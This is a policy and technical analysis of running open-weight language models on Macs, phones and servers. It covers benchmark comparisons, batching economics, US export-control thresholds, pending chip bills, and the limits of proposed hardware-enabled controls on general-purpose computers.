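Both open and closed models have improved greatly since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, released a harder version of its Intelligence Index. At least 40% of the score comes from agent tasks in which the model edits code or works in a terminal. Most of the index uses private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test.

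| Model | Index score | Weights | Smallest practical Apple setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | closed | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | closed | none |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | closed | none |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | not yet released in October | two linked 512 GB Macs, if it is as large as Kimi K3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46 or less | open | one 256 GB Mac |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of the two leading models whose weights were already public. A single 256 GB Mac can run it, but only with heavy quantization, which probably lowers its score. The best closed model led the best open-weight one by 12 points, compared with 3 before the new version. Closed models' lead evidently depends on the test, and on long agent tasks it may be larger than an average lag of four months suggests.

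Agent scores are also rising fast below the top tier. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) gives the model an overall score of 31, up from 13 for its predecessor. The model's American developer planned to release the weights later. Inkling 2 Small scored 46% on a test of office automation and 25% on FrontierCode, which measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's code. Its predecessor scored 5% on both. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a closed model running at medium effort, scored 11% on FrontierCode but 30% on terminal tasks, compared with 13% for Inkling 2 Small.

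People who use these models for work report similar progress. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that almost nobody had done economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Viticci, whose personal assistants ran on an M5 Ultra, also used local models as helpers to GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding app. That was one enthusiast's experience over a few days, but it involved long agent sessions, which the Stanford study mostly left out.

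### Batching

If 64 people are waiting for answers, a GPU can read the weights once and apply them to 64 tokens, one from each conversation. This is called batching. The extra arithmetic costs little until the batch becomes very large. Each conversation does need its own KV cache, so for a dense model the limit is:

total tokens per second ≤ users × bandwidth ÷ (weights + users × KV cache per user)

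The B200 GPU reads memory at 8,000 GB/s. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and 1,000 tokens of conversation add about 0.13 GB. The GPU has to read all of this to generate each token, so one user could get at most about 500 tokens per second. With 64 users, each with a 1,000-token conversation, the GPU could read the model once for all of them. It would then read 24.4 GB for every 64 tokens, and its total output could reach 21,000 tokens per second, about 42 times as much.

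Saad-Falcon and colleagues' measurements on the B200 give almost the same ratio. With Qwen3-8B, each query used 6,449 joules when the GPU handled queries one at a time and 548 when it handled 64 at once. Average power rose from 255 to 883 watts. Dividing energy by power gives 25 seconds of GPU time per query without batching and 0.62 seconds with it, a 41-fold increase in output. Each of the 64 users would wait about 40 seconds for an answer. The study's figures imply 43 seconds on an M4 Max, so a batched GPU can seem no faster than a Mac to each user, even though it answers nearly 70 times as many queries in the same time.

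For a single user, the B200 was less than twice as fast as the M4 Max, despite having almost 15 times the memory bandwidth. Something other than memory must have slowed it down, so it could probably have run much faster.

A large batch, like a long prompt, uses nearly all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Batching still cut energy per query by a factor of nearly 20 for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 12 for Qwen3-8B.

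A Mac can also batch requests if its owner runs several agents at once. Processing eight tokens together would raise output only about 1.6-fold on the older Apple chips that Yemets and colleagues tested, though the M5's matrix units should improve on that.

### One Mac and one server

gpt-oss-120b makes a useful comparison because it runs well on both kinds of machine. On the M4 Max, the Stanford figures imply about 99 seconds per query. On a B200 handling 64 queries at once, they imply about 0.6 seconds, assuming the GPU drew 883 watts as before. One B200 therefore does the work of about 160 M4 Max machines. An M4 Max generates around 50 tokens per second with this model, which puts the B200 at roughly 8,000. A server with eight B200s can keep a copy of the model on each, for a total of 64,000 tokens per second.

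For the Mac, the table uses the 114 tokens per second that Lawton measured on an M5 Ultra with a model of similar size. It assumes that both machines run continuously for four years and that the server costs $500,000.

| | Mac Studio, M5 Ultra, 256 GB | Server with eight B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10,799 | $500,000 (assumed) |
| Tokens per second | 114 | 64,000 |
| Tokens per day | 9.8 million | 5.5 billion |
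| Tokens per dollar of hardware | 1.3 million | 16 million |
| Hardware cost per million tokens | $0.75 | $0.06 |

The server produces as many tokens as 560 Macs, at a twelfth of the hardware cost per token. Its cost advantage doesn't depend much on the assumed price, since 560 Macs would cost about $6 million. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about 11 cents per million tokens for the Mac and about a cent for the server.

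At two hours of use a day, the Mac's hardware cost rises to $9 per million tokens. Providers charged $0.60 per million output tokens for the same model in August 2025. The Mac's cost looks reasonable next to that price if it runs day and night, but few people keep one that busy. A provider can fill idle time with other customers' requests.

Nearly 10 million tokens a day is a lot for one person, enough for about 20,000 chat answers of 500 tokens each. A restriction on discrete GPUs would hardly affect someone who wants to run a few agents. It would be a serious obstacle to running tens of thousands, because that would require buying, housing and managing hundreds of Macs in place of each server.

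Together, computers that people already own could supply more inference. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues estimate in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* that the United States has 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI hardware, and that using them would add 30% to 40% to the country's usable inference capacity. Their framework measures capacity by the power that chips can draw and the accuracy they achieve per watt, so it probably gives too little weight to batching. If 75 million of these computers were each as fast as an M4 Max, together they would match about 1.1 million B200s running Qwen3-8B with batching, but most are much slower. They also belong to millions of owners. A government or company might organize them through software updates, but a buyer trying to get around GPU restrictions could not easily do so.

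### Ord's argument about inference scaling

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the amount of computation a user can afford is becoming more important than access to the weights. He explains that developers used to improve models mainly by spending more on training, and anyone who downloaded the weights got the benefit for free. Reasoning models improve further by generating more tokens for each task, which the user has to pay for. If most progress came that way, open-weight models would be less useful to the people who download them, less dangerous if misused and less important strategically.

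Ord offers a rule of thumb for the trade-off:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using 100 times as much inference would therefore have the same effect as about 25 times as much training (10^1.4). By this rule, someone who has the weights but cannot run the extra inference is left with a much weaker model.

Token use has grown as Ord expected. Artificial Analysis reports that Inkling 2 Small used about 150,000 output tokens per task on the index, four times as many as its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort used about 31,000. The table shows how long local machines would take to generate outputs of this length at the speeds given in earlier sections.

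| Machine and model | Tokens per second | 31,000 tokens | 150,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Ultra, 125-billion-parameter model | 114 | 4.5 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Four linked M5 Ultras, Muse Spark Open | 36.7 | 14 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Flagship phone, 7-billion-parameter model | 14.6 | 35 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Two-processor EPYC server, DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 74 minutes | 6 hours |

Real tasks would take longer, because decoding slows as the context grows and an agent also has to process files and tool results. On the phone, 150,000 tokens would use more than 80% of a battery charge even if the chip did not overheat. But a single Mac can finish a typical task within half an hour or so, and about 65 in a day. The amount of inference that leading models used per task in 2026 was therefore still practical for open-weight models running locally.

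After another hundredfold increase, a task would need 15 million tokens and take the M5 Ultra a day and a half. The eight-GPU server could finish it in about four minutes if the work split into many parallel attempts. Someone with one important problem, such as finding a flaw in a particular program, might accept the wait. Ord similarly notes, in discussing rules based on training compute, that a user could apply an extreme amount of inference to a small number of tasks. The slower speed is a much greater disadvantage for anyone with thousands of such problems.

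The argument also assumes that most of the additional inference happens when people use the model. Ord describes an alternative in which developers use it during training, by having a model reason at length and then training a new model on the results. The new model can do some of the same work with less reasoning. If its developer releases the weights, local users get that ability without having to run the computation that produced it.

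Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarizes research showing that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A task that takes a Mac a day and a half with one year's models may therefore take a few hours with the next year's, although by then closed models will be doing harder tasks.

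## US export rules: which of these chips they reach

Since October 2022, the United States has required companies to get a license to export the fastest AI chips to China and certain other countries. Anyone inside the US can still buy them. No other large restriction on AI chips is in force, so these rules are the best evidence of which chips a restriction would cover in practice. They cover data-center GPUs, the top gaming card and possibly the largest server CPUs, but not Macs or phones.

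### The thresholds

The Export Administration Regulations list controlled goods in numbered entries. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. The main limits in 3A090 date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, had at first restricted only chips that combined fast arithmetic with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 data-center GPU with a slower connection. The 2023 rule dropped the connection test and measured arithmetic alone:

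total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The calculation adds up the theoretical peak speeds of all the processors on the chip. It counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. It then multiplies the speed by the number of bits, so the many chips that run 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit get the same score for both. Some makers double their advertised figures by assuming that the chip can skip zeros, but the rule does not count this doubling.

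The second measure, performance density, is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. It stops a company from avoiding the limit by selling several small, fast chips instead of one large one.

| Paragraph | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
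| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A chip that its maker did not design or market for data centers is exempt unless its total processing performance reaches 4,800. At or above that level, it falls under 3A090.a, but an exporter who wants to ship it to China can notify the bureau and wait for a reply instead of applying for a full license. The buyer's planned use does not affect the exemption, although separate rules bar sales to military users and blacklisted companies.

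The limits apply to each chip separately, so linking four Mac Studios does not bring them under the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also restricted parts for Chinese supercomputers. But its definition of a supercomputer starts at 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which would take thousands of Macs to reach.

### The formula applied to five chips

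Nvidia's H200 is a data-center GPU from 2024. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives its speed as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

That is more than three times the main limit.

Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the RTX 5090. This figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip skips zeros, so only half of it, or 1,676 trillion, counts under the rule. Multiplying by the number of bits, 4, gives 6,704, about 40% over the limit of 4,800. Nvidia therefore made a slower version for China, the RTX 5090 D, advertised at 2,375 trillion operations per second. The same calculation gives 4,750, just under the limit.

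The M5 Ultra's score has to be estimated. Its GPU runs at about 110 trillion 16-bit operations per second, based on the earlier comparison with Nvidia's DGX Spark, which gives a score of roughly 1,800. The chip's Neural Engines also count. They add about 600 if there are two, each as fast as the 38 trillion operations per second that Apple gave for the M4's, and if that figure is for 8-bit numbers. The total of 2,400 is half the limit for a chip not designed for data centers. If Apple had designed the M5 Ultra for data centers, that score could have put it under 3A090.b. By similar arithmetic, the DGX Spark's GB10 chip scores about 2,000.

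Server CPUs come closer to the limits than one might expect. Chen, Xie and colleagues, who developed KTransformers, gave a peak of 73.7 trillion 16-bit operations per second for a 36-core Xeon with AMX matrix instructions, which works out to a score of 1,179. Intel's DeepSeek-R1 test used the 128-core Xeon 6980P. At the same speed per core, that chip would reach about 262 trillion operations per second, a score of about 4,200. A higher clock speed could raise the score past 4,800.

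Intel sells the 6980P for data centers, so the exemption does not apply. With a score of 4,200, the chip reaches the density threshold of 1.6 unless its silicon covers more than about 2,600 square millimeters, which is unlikely. By these figures, it may need a license for export to China. It is less clear that 3A090 applies to CPUs at all. The entry's examples include GPUs, neural processors and other accelerators but not CPUs, though the list is not exhaustive.

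Phone chips are far below every limit. Chen, Xu and colleagues, who tested speculative decoding on phones, listed 73 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the NPU in the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3. Multiplying 73 by 8 bits gives a total processing performance of 584, and the GPU and CPU would add relatively little. Newer chips are faster, but a phone chip would have to be about eight times as fast as the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 to lose the exemption.

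| Chip | Total processing performance | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Covered by 3A090? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 141 | yes |
| GeForce RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 | 32 | yes, with a lighter procedure |
| Xeon 6980P | about 4,200 (estimate) | 845 | 768 in Intel's test | possibly |
| M5 Ultra | about 2,400 (estimate) | 1,200 | up to 512 | no |
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | about 600 (estimate) | 77 | up to 16 in most phones | no |

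Mac Studios may not stay exempt. A later model twice as fast as the M5 Ultra would reach the 4,800 threshold and face the same rules as a gaming card. Apple claims a larger speed increase than that for the M5 Ultra itself.

### What the measure leaves out

Total processing performance is a good guide to speed in prefill and training, but it doesn't measure memory capacity or bandwidth, which matter more for decode. The M5 Ultra, which Apple can sell in China without a license, scores just over a third as high as the RTX 5090 but has two-thirds of its bandwidth and up to 16 times its memory.

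The RTX 5090 D shows the gap especially clearly. Nvidia cut the card's arithmetic speed by 29% but left its 32 GB of memory and its memory bandwidth unchanged. A buyer in China would wait longer for the first token of an answer, but the card had the same limit on decode speed as the unrestricted version.

Nvidia also designed a data-center chip for China after the 2023 rule. This chip, the H20, had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but reads memory at 4,000 GB/s compared with the H100's 3,350. For one user with a model that fits on either chip, the H20 can therefore decode faster than the H100.

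The US government closed this gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia directly that the H20, and any chip with comparable memory or connection bandwidth, needed a license. The memory bandwidth limit was reportedly 1,400 GB/s. That summer, Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090 D with a version that had 24 GB of memory and 1,344 GB/s of bandwidth. The M5 Ultra, at 1,200 GB/s, is also below the reported limit.

A bandwidth limit low enough to include large Macs would still miss ordinary laptops and desktops, which can run smaller mixture-of-experts models at a comfortable speed. A limit that covered those machines too would apply to nearly every new computer.

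### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued two rules that would have widened the controls. In the first, often called the AI diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended license requirements for advanced chips to most of the world. It also restricted exports of model weights for the first time, but only for advanced closed-weight models, so the rule would not have stopped anyone from downloading an open-weight model to run on a Mac. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, 2026).

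The second was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It aimed to stop Chinese companies from ordering restricted chips from foreign factories under false descriptions. A factory must now presume that an advanced processor falls under 3A090.a unless, for example, the processor has an approved designer or fewer than 30 billion transistors. Large consumer chips exceed that count, but the bureau's list of approved designers includes Apple, Intel and Qualcomm, so the presumption makes little difference to the machines in earlier sections.

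The next major change loosened the controls. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. The bureau had refused licenses for such chips by default. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

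The chip must already be on sale in the US, and exports must not delay orders from American customers. For each product, the total performance shipped to China can be no more than half the total shipped to US customers. An independent laboratory in the US must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The 2026 rule added memory bandwidth to the published regulations for reviewing these chips. Its definition of bandwidth could apply to any computer because it counts all traffic between a processor and its memory chips, whether the memory is stacked beside the processor or separate. But regulators use bandwidth only to determine which already controlled chips get the more lenient review. A chip below the arithmetic limits does not need a license under this rule, however fast its memory is.

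A 25% import tariff introduced at the same time also uses both measures. According to EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, one of the tariff's bands covers chips that score between 14,000 and 17,500 and have memory bandwidth within a set range. The H200's score is in that band, and every other chip in the table scores far below it.

### Controls on high-bandwidth memory

The stacked memory in data-center GPUs is called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The bureau added a control on these stacks in December 2024, as paragraph 3A090.c. It applies when the bandwidth is more than 2 GB/s for each square millimeter of the stack's package:

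bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ package area in mm²

Current HBM stacks exceed this limit. The 2026 generation delivers up to 2,048 GB/s from a package of roughly 140 square millimeters, or about 15 GB/s per square millimeter. A phone's LPDDR5X memory delivers 85 GB/s from a package of perhaps 170 square millimeters, or 0.5 GB/s per square millimeter. The memory chips on an RTX 5090 reach about 0.7. These are estimates, but ordinary memory is so far below the limit that exact package sizes hardly matter. The regulatory paragraph covers only HBM in any case.

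The control therefore has no effect on Macs, phones, gaming cards or servers with standard memory modules. It also does not apply to memory stacks already packaged with a processor. The bureau judges an H200 by its computing performance, and would do the same for Intel's Xeon Max, the server CPU with stacked memory that Yang, Fang and colleagues tested. The control mainly targets Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and need to buy stacks from abroad.

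### The case for measuring arithmetic

The bureau justified its 2022 rule by citing China's military modernization and the use of advanced chips and supercomputers in AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips doing arithmetic for weeks or months, so a measure of arithmetic speed suits the bureau's aim. The bureau never meant these rules to stop people from running models at home.

Macs would be poor substitutes for restricted GPUs in training. In Apple's training demonstration, four linked M3 Ultras processed 600 tokens per second with a 9-billion-parameter model. At that rate, training on a trillion tokens would take 53 years, and developers now train models of that size on many trillions. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a single H200 running at 40% of its peak would process about 7,300 tokens per second, 12 times as many as the four Macs.

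The rule also restricts large-scale inference fairly well, because batching makes arithmetic speed matter more. Replacing one eight-GPU server would take about 560 Macs.

But the case for ignoring bandwidth has weakened since 2023. Developers train reasoning models partly by having them write many attempts at a problem and rewarding the successful ones. Writing those attempts is decode, so a chip like the H20 can do a useful share of the work even though its arithmetic is slow. This is a reason to limit the bandwidth of data-center chips, as the government did in 2025. It gives the bureau little reason to restrict Macs, since training a leading model would still take an enormous number of them.

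Ending the consumer exemption would burden American companies, which would need permission for many ordinary sales. Buyers abroad could still run smaller models on computers they already own.

### The Chip Security Act and AI OVERWATCH Act

Two bills in Congress would add to the current rules. The Chip Security Act would require some way, such as inspections or location checks, to tell whether exported AI chips have been diverted to a prohibited country. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a chance to block individual chip sales. Both have bipartisan support. According to American Compass, a conservative think tank that backs them, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March.

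The Chip Security Act has become narrower since its introduction in May 2025. The Senate text (U.S. Congress) covered any chip classified under 3A090, which would have included the RTX 5090. A July 2025 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives allowed the Commerce Department to limit the bill to products marketed for AI data centers. By June 2026, this limit was part of the definition itself. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Huizenga (2026) offered for the annual defense bill, covers only chips designed or marketed for data centers.

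Huizenga's version also excludes CPUs, so it would not cover the Xeon 6980P, but it would leave 3A090 unchanged. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States.

The AI OVERWATCH Act has the same two exclusions in the version that Representative Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the defense bill. Its arithmetic limits match the outer edge of 3A090. It would also cover any data-center chip that meets one of these limits, regardless of its arithmetic speed:

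- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s
- connection bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s
- a combined total of at least 1,700 GB/s

The bill would therefore write into law a test that covers chips like the H20. It would also ban sales to China of chips that score 21,000 or more, and require the government to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving sales of slower ones. The RTX 5090's memory is fast enough to meet the first limit, but the card is exempt because Nvidia sells it for desktops. This exemption has no upper limit on speed, whereas the one in 3A090 ends at 4,800.

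Neither bill had become law by mid-November. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished in July by Senator Banks's office, said the Senate's defense bill would probably include both. In August, Semafor reported that the White House opposed them. Both were still under discussion on November 13, when Newsroom America published *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the defense bill's final text in December. Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to start requiring the security measures.

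## Controls built into chips: which processors the proposals cover

US export rules take effect when a company ships a chip abroad. After delivery, the exporter often cannot tell who is using the chip or what for. Some researchers therefore want to build controls into the chip itself. These controls, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, would report on or restrict what the chip does. The location checks in the Chip Security Act could work this way.

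In principle, a government could require such a function in every processor, including those in Macs, phones and ordinary servers. None of the main proposals goes that far, and most exclude personal computers by design.

### How the mechanisms work

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) surveys 20 measures and rates how close each is to use. Some, such as data-center inspections, need no change to the chip. Each measure inside the chip either establishes where the chip is, records what it has done, or stops it from working.

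To check a chip's location, trusted servers send it a coded challenge and time its reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, because even light couldn't make a longer round trip in that time. Ansari considers a software version feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

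A chip could record its activity by counting its own operations. Nvidia's H100 data-center GPU already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them poorly protected against deliberate falsification. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, adds a second processor that checks everything passing in and out of the AI chip. The chip and the second processor sit in a sealed enclosure that erases the second processor's secret keys if someone opens it.

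A chip could also require a digital license that a regulator renews periodically. In one design, a GPU whose license has expired drops to 1% of its normal speed. Another design spreads 10,000 small off-switches across the chip. Each would use 40,000 transistors, so together they would add 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

Operation counters and off-switches still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take four more years to become widespread. If chip makers started now, most data-center chips would have these functions between 2032 and 2034. Ansari also notes that most of the 20 measures are aimed at training. The proposals mostly leave out inference on home machines.

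### What each proposal covers

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for regulating AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The first of their five principles for limiting such regulation is to exclude small-scale AI hardware and chips not meant for AI. They estimated that data-center AI chips were less than 1% of the advanced chips made in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule covering only those chips would leave nearly everyone's computers unaffected.

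Sastry and colleagues accepted the drawbacks of this choice. They wrote that hardware controls could not reliably reach the machines needed to run a few copies of a small model, and that risky abilities would increasingly become available on "ungovernable" hardware. They also warned that consumer and AI hardware might become harder to separate. Large Macs are an example, since they are consumer products that can hold models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

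The main report on flexible guarantees leaves open which chips the controls would cover. In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) list the questions an international body would have to settle, including what counts as an AI-relevant chip and whether to make exceptions for consumer GPUs. A government could exempt powerful consumer chips, register them or ban their sale. Aarne and Petrie expect an exemption would probably work, as long as governments stop anyone from stockpiling the chips. They argue that large companies and states could not secretly use consumer GPUs in bulk, and that a single buyer taking a large share of the supply would be easy to notice.

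They recognize that a malicious user could still run or fine-tune a model on a few consumer GPUs. They argue that such a user would probably not have a powerful model's weights, because the guarantees would protect those weights in data centers. This argument does not apply to open-weight models such as Muse Spark Open or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drew the boundary by quantity instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. Their draft treaty defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, gives GPUs and NPUs as examples, and allows for other hardware that people could repurpose. Because no clear line separates AI chips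 from the rest, they set a limit on the size of a cluster. Governments would have to monitor any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either of two respects:

- a combined total processing performance of 253,184
- 1,280 GB of accelerator memory

The table applies both limits to machines from earlier sections, using the same estimates of processing performance as for the export rules. It counts all of a machine's main memory as accelerator memory, although the draft does not make clear whether it should be counted this way.

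| Hardware | Share of the performance limit | Share of the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| One GeForce RTX 5090 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| One M5 Ultra Mac, 512 GB | 0.9% | 40% |
| Four M5 Ultra Macs, 256 GB each | 3.8% | 80% |
| Four M5 Ultra Macs, 512 GB each | 3.8% | 160% |
| Server with two Xeon 6980Ps, 1.5 TB | 3.3% | 120% |
| Server with eight H100s | 50% | 50% |

Reaching the limit would take more than 100 M5 Ultras if measured by arithmetic speed, but only three with 512 GB each if measured by memory. The four Macs that Apple lent to reviewers in 2025 had 1,536 GB in total, so they would also have needed monitoring. Four 256 GB Macs, the best-value setup for Muse Spark Open, would not need monitoring.

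The case for counting a Mac's memory is strong, because the GPU uses that memory directly. It is weaker for the Xeon server, which has no GPU. If all memory counted, an office with 41 laptops of 32 GB each would exceed the limit, because the draft treats chips in the same place as one cluster. Scher and colleagues cannot have intended this, since they chose 16 H100s partly to avoid affecting hobbyists and consumers. They leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex that negotiators would write.

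A cluster over the limit could keep operating under inspection, and its owner could still run existing models on it. Scher and colleagues write that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using weights that are already public. They instead propose stopping large modifications by banning further training of existing models beyond 10²³ operations and requiring approval for any training run above 10²².

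Local inference uses far less arithmetic than that. Apple's four-Mac cluster, generating 36.7 tokens per second from a model with 42 billion active parameters, performs about 3 trillion operations per second. It would have to run nonstop for a century to reach 10²² operations, so a counter set to detect training would not flag it.

A year earlier, two of the institute's researchers, Scher and Thiergart (2024), pointed out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a laptop could already run small models. If small models ever became dangerous enough, they wrote, governments might have to monitor such machines too, which would reduce privacy. They did not work out how this monitoring would be done. One control they examined in detail would limit the connections between groups of chips tightly enough to prevent large training runs while still allowing inference.

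### Ansari's fallback for private machines

Ansari (2026) followed in September with a second survey, *Beyond Training*, which rates 20 ways to govern AI when people use it, such as identity checks, rate limits and output filters. Fifteen already have some commercial basis. The evidence comes from Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the ratings describe models that people reach through a company's servers.

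Most of these measures fail when a model runs on a private laptop, because no provider handles the request. For that case, Ansari relies instead on hardware control of "the accelerators the inference runs on" and refers readers to the April survey, which mostly describes controls for data-center chips and large training runs. Cloud billing records do not cover a privately owned machine. Power monitoring can find a data center, but an M5 Ultra draws about 300 watts at most. Off-switches could work in any chip, but the designs Ansari describes are for AI accelerators.

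Falling back to the CPU makes most sense on a desktop with a graphics card. A regulator could require a license for the card, and an owner without a license would have to use the CPU instead. Models would run noticeably slower, especially during prefill, but small mixture-of-experts models would still run comfortably.

The NPU is the closest thing a phone has to a separate accelerator. Disabling it would make the phone much slower at reading long prompts, but the tests on the OnePlus 15 showed that it would barely affect decode.

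In a Mac, the GPU does most of the computation for a language model, but it also draws the screen. A license that reduced the GPU to 1% of its speed would make the whole computer nearly unusable. A narrower license could block only AI calculations, but it would need a way to distinguish them from graphics. The CPU would also remain available, and the first version of llama.cpp ran only on the CPU.

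An ordinary server has nothing for the fallback to control. Intel, for example, ran the full DeepSeek-R1 on a server using only its CPUs. To cover that server, a government would have to treat its CPUs as AI accelerators, although the same chips also run websites, databases and payrolls.

### Where a control could sit in a general-purpose computer

A control on a general-purpose machine has to distinguish a language model from the other programs the machine runs. Designers could put the control in several places, and each would give it different information.

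A CPU's instructions show what arithmetic a program performs. A counter could track the share of multiply-and-add operations, a possible sign of AI work according to Ansari's April survey. The survey also reports that classifiers using signals such as power draw and memory traffic identified AI training with 95% accuracy in data from a research supercomputer. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against users who disguise their work.

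Even if nobody disguised their tasks, 95% accuracy would be too low for personal computers. Suppose one in 100 demanding tasks on a PC is a language model, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about every kind of task. Out of 10,000 such tasks, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 language models and wrongly flag 495 other tasks. About five in six alarms would be false, affecting people such as photo editors, engineers and gamers, whose software uses the same arithmetic as language models.

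A chip maker could instead put a license on the matrix instructions alone. Intel already sells some server features this way through its Intel On Demand program. Withholding Intel's AMX instructions would slow prefill, but decode can use the older AVX-512 instructions. Blocking those as well would slow scientific software, video processing and many other programs.

The memory controller, which handles all reads and writes to main memory, could detect the heavy traffic that decode produces. A dense model reads the same several gigabytes for every token, in nearly the same order. But database searches and scientific simulations also read large amounts of data repeatedly, and the controller has no information about what the data means.

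It could simply cap the speed for everyone. Holding an 8-billion-parameter model to five tokens per second, about the speed at which people read, would require this limit:

4.5 GB per token × 5 tokens per second = 22.5 GB/s

That is a quarter of an ordinary desktop's bandwidth and about a seventh of an M5 laptop's. The cap would severely slow every demanding program, yet a mixture-of-experts model that reads 1.7 GB per token could still generate 13 tokens per second.

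The operating system has better information, because programs open files through it. It could look for model files, which are large and often labelled, as GGUF files are. To separate permitted models from forbidden ones, it would need a list of known files, as antivirus software does. But each quantization or fine-tuned version is a different file, and one popular model can have hundreds. The system would also have to examine private files on every machine. In 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos bound for its cloud service against a list of known child abuse images. The plan met strong opposition, and Apple dropped it the following year.

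A locked device checks at start-up that its operating system carries the maker's digital signature, and the operating system then runs only apps that have passed review. Reviewers could reject apps that contain an inference framework, but they would need a way to separate chat apps from the many others that use models for translation, dictation or photo editing. A search for llama.cpp's code would also flag the Firefox web browser, which contains part of it. Independent developers would bear most of the burden, since they would have to show that each app's model was acceptable.

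The NPU's driver, the software that prepares work for it, receives the most information about what is being run, because developers usually give it a complete description of the model, including the number and shape of its layers. The driver could refuse models above a certain size with few mistakes, and would allow most ordinary uses, such as camera effects. But this control is also the easiest to avoid, because the same model runs on the CPU and GPU.

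Nvidia tried a similar control in 2021, when it sold gaming graphics cards during a shortage that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut its speed by about half. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the limit, and by 2022 miners had software that restored full speed. Ethereum mining was a single fixed procedure, so it was much easier to recognize than language models, whose designs change every few months.

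### iPhones, Macs and open PCs

How well any of these controls would work depends on who decides what software the machine runs. On an iPhone, Apple largely decides. The phone starts only an operating system that Apple has signed, and most people get their apps from Apple's store. In the European Union, other stores can also offer apps, but Apple still checks those apps. Apple also decides which apps may use the extra memory that larger models need. If a government ordered Apple to block certain models, a single update could reach most iPhones in use.

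Macs are more open. They check the operating system at start-up by default, but the owner can relax this check and install a different system. Owners can also run programs from outside Apple's store or build them from source code, as many users of llama.cpp do.

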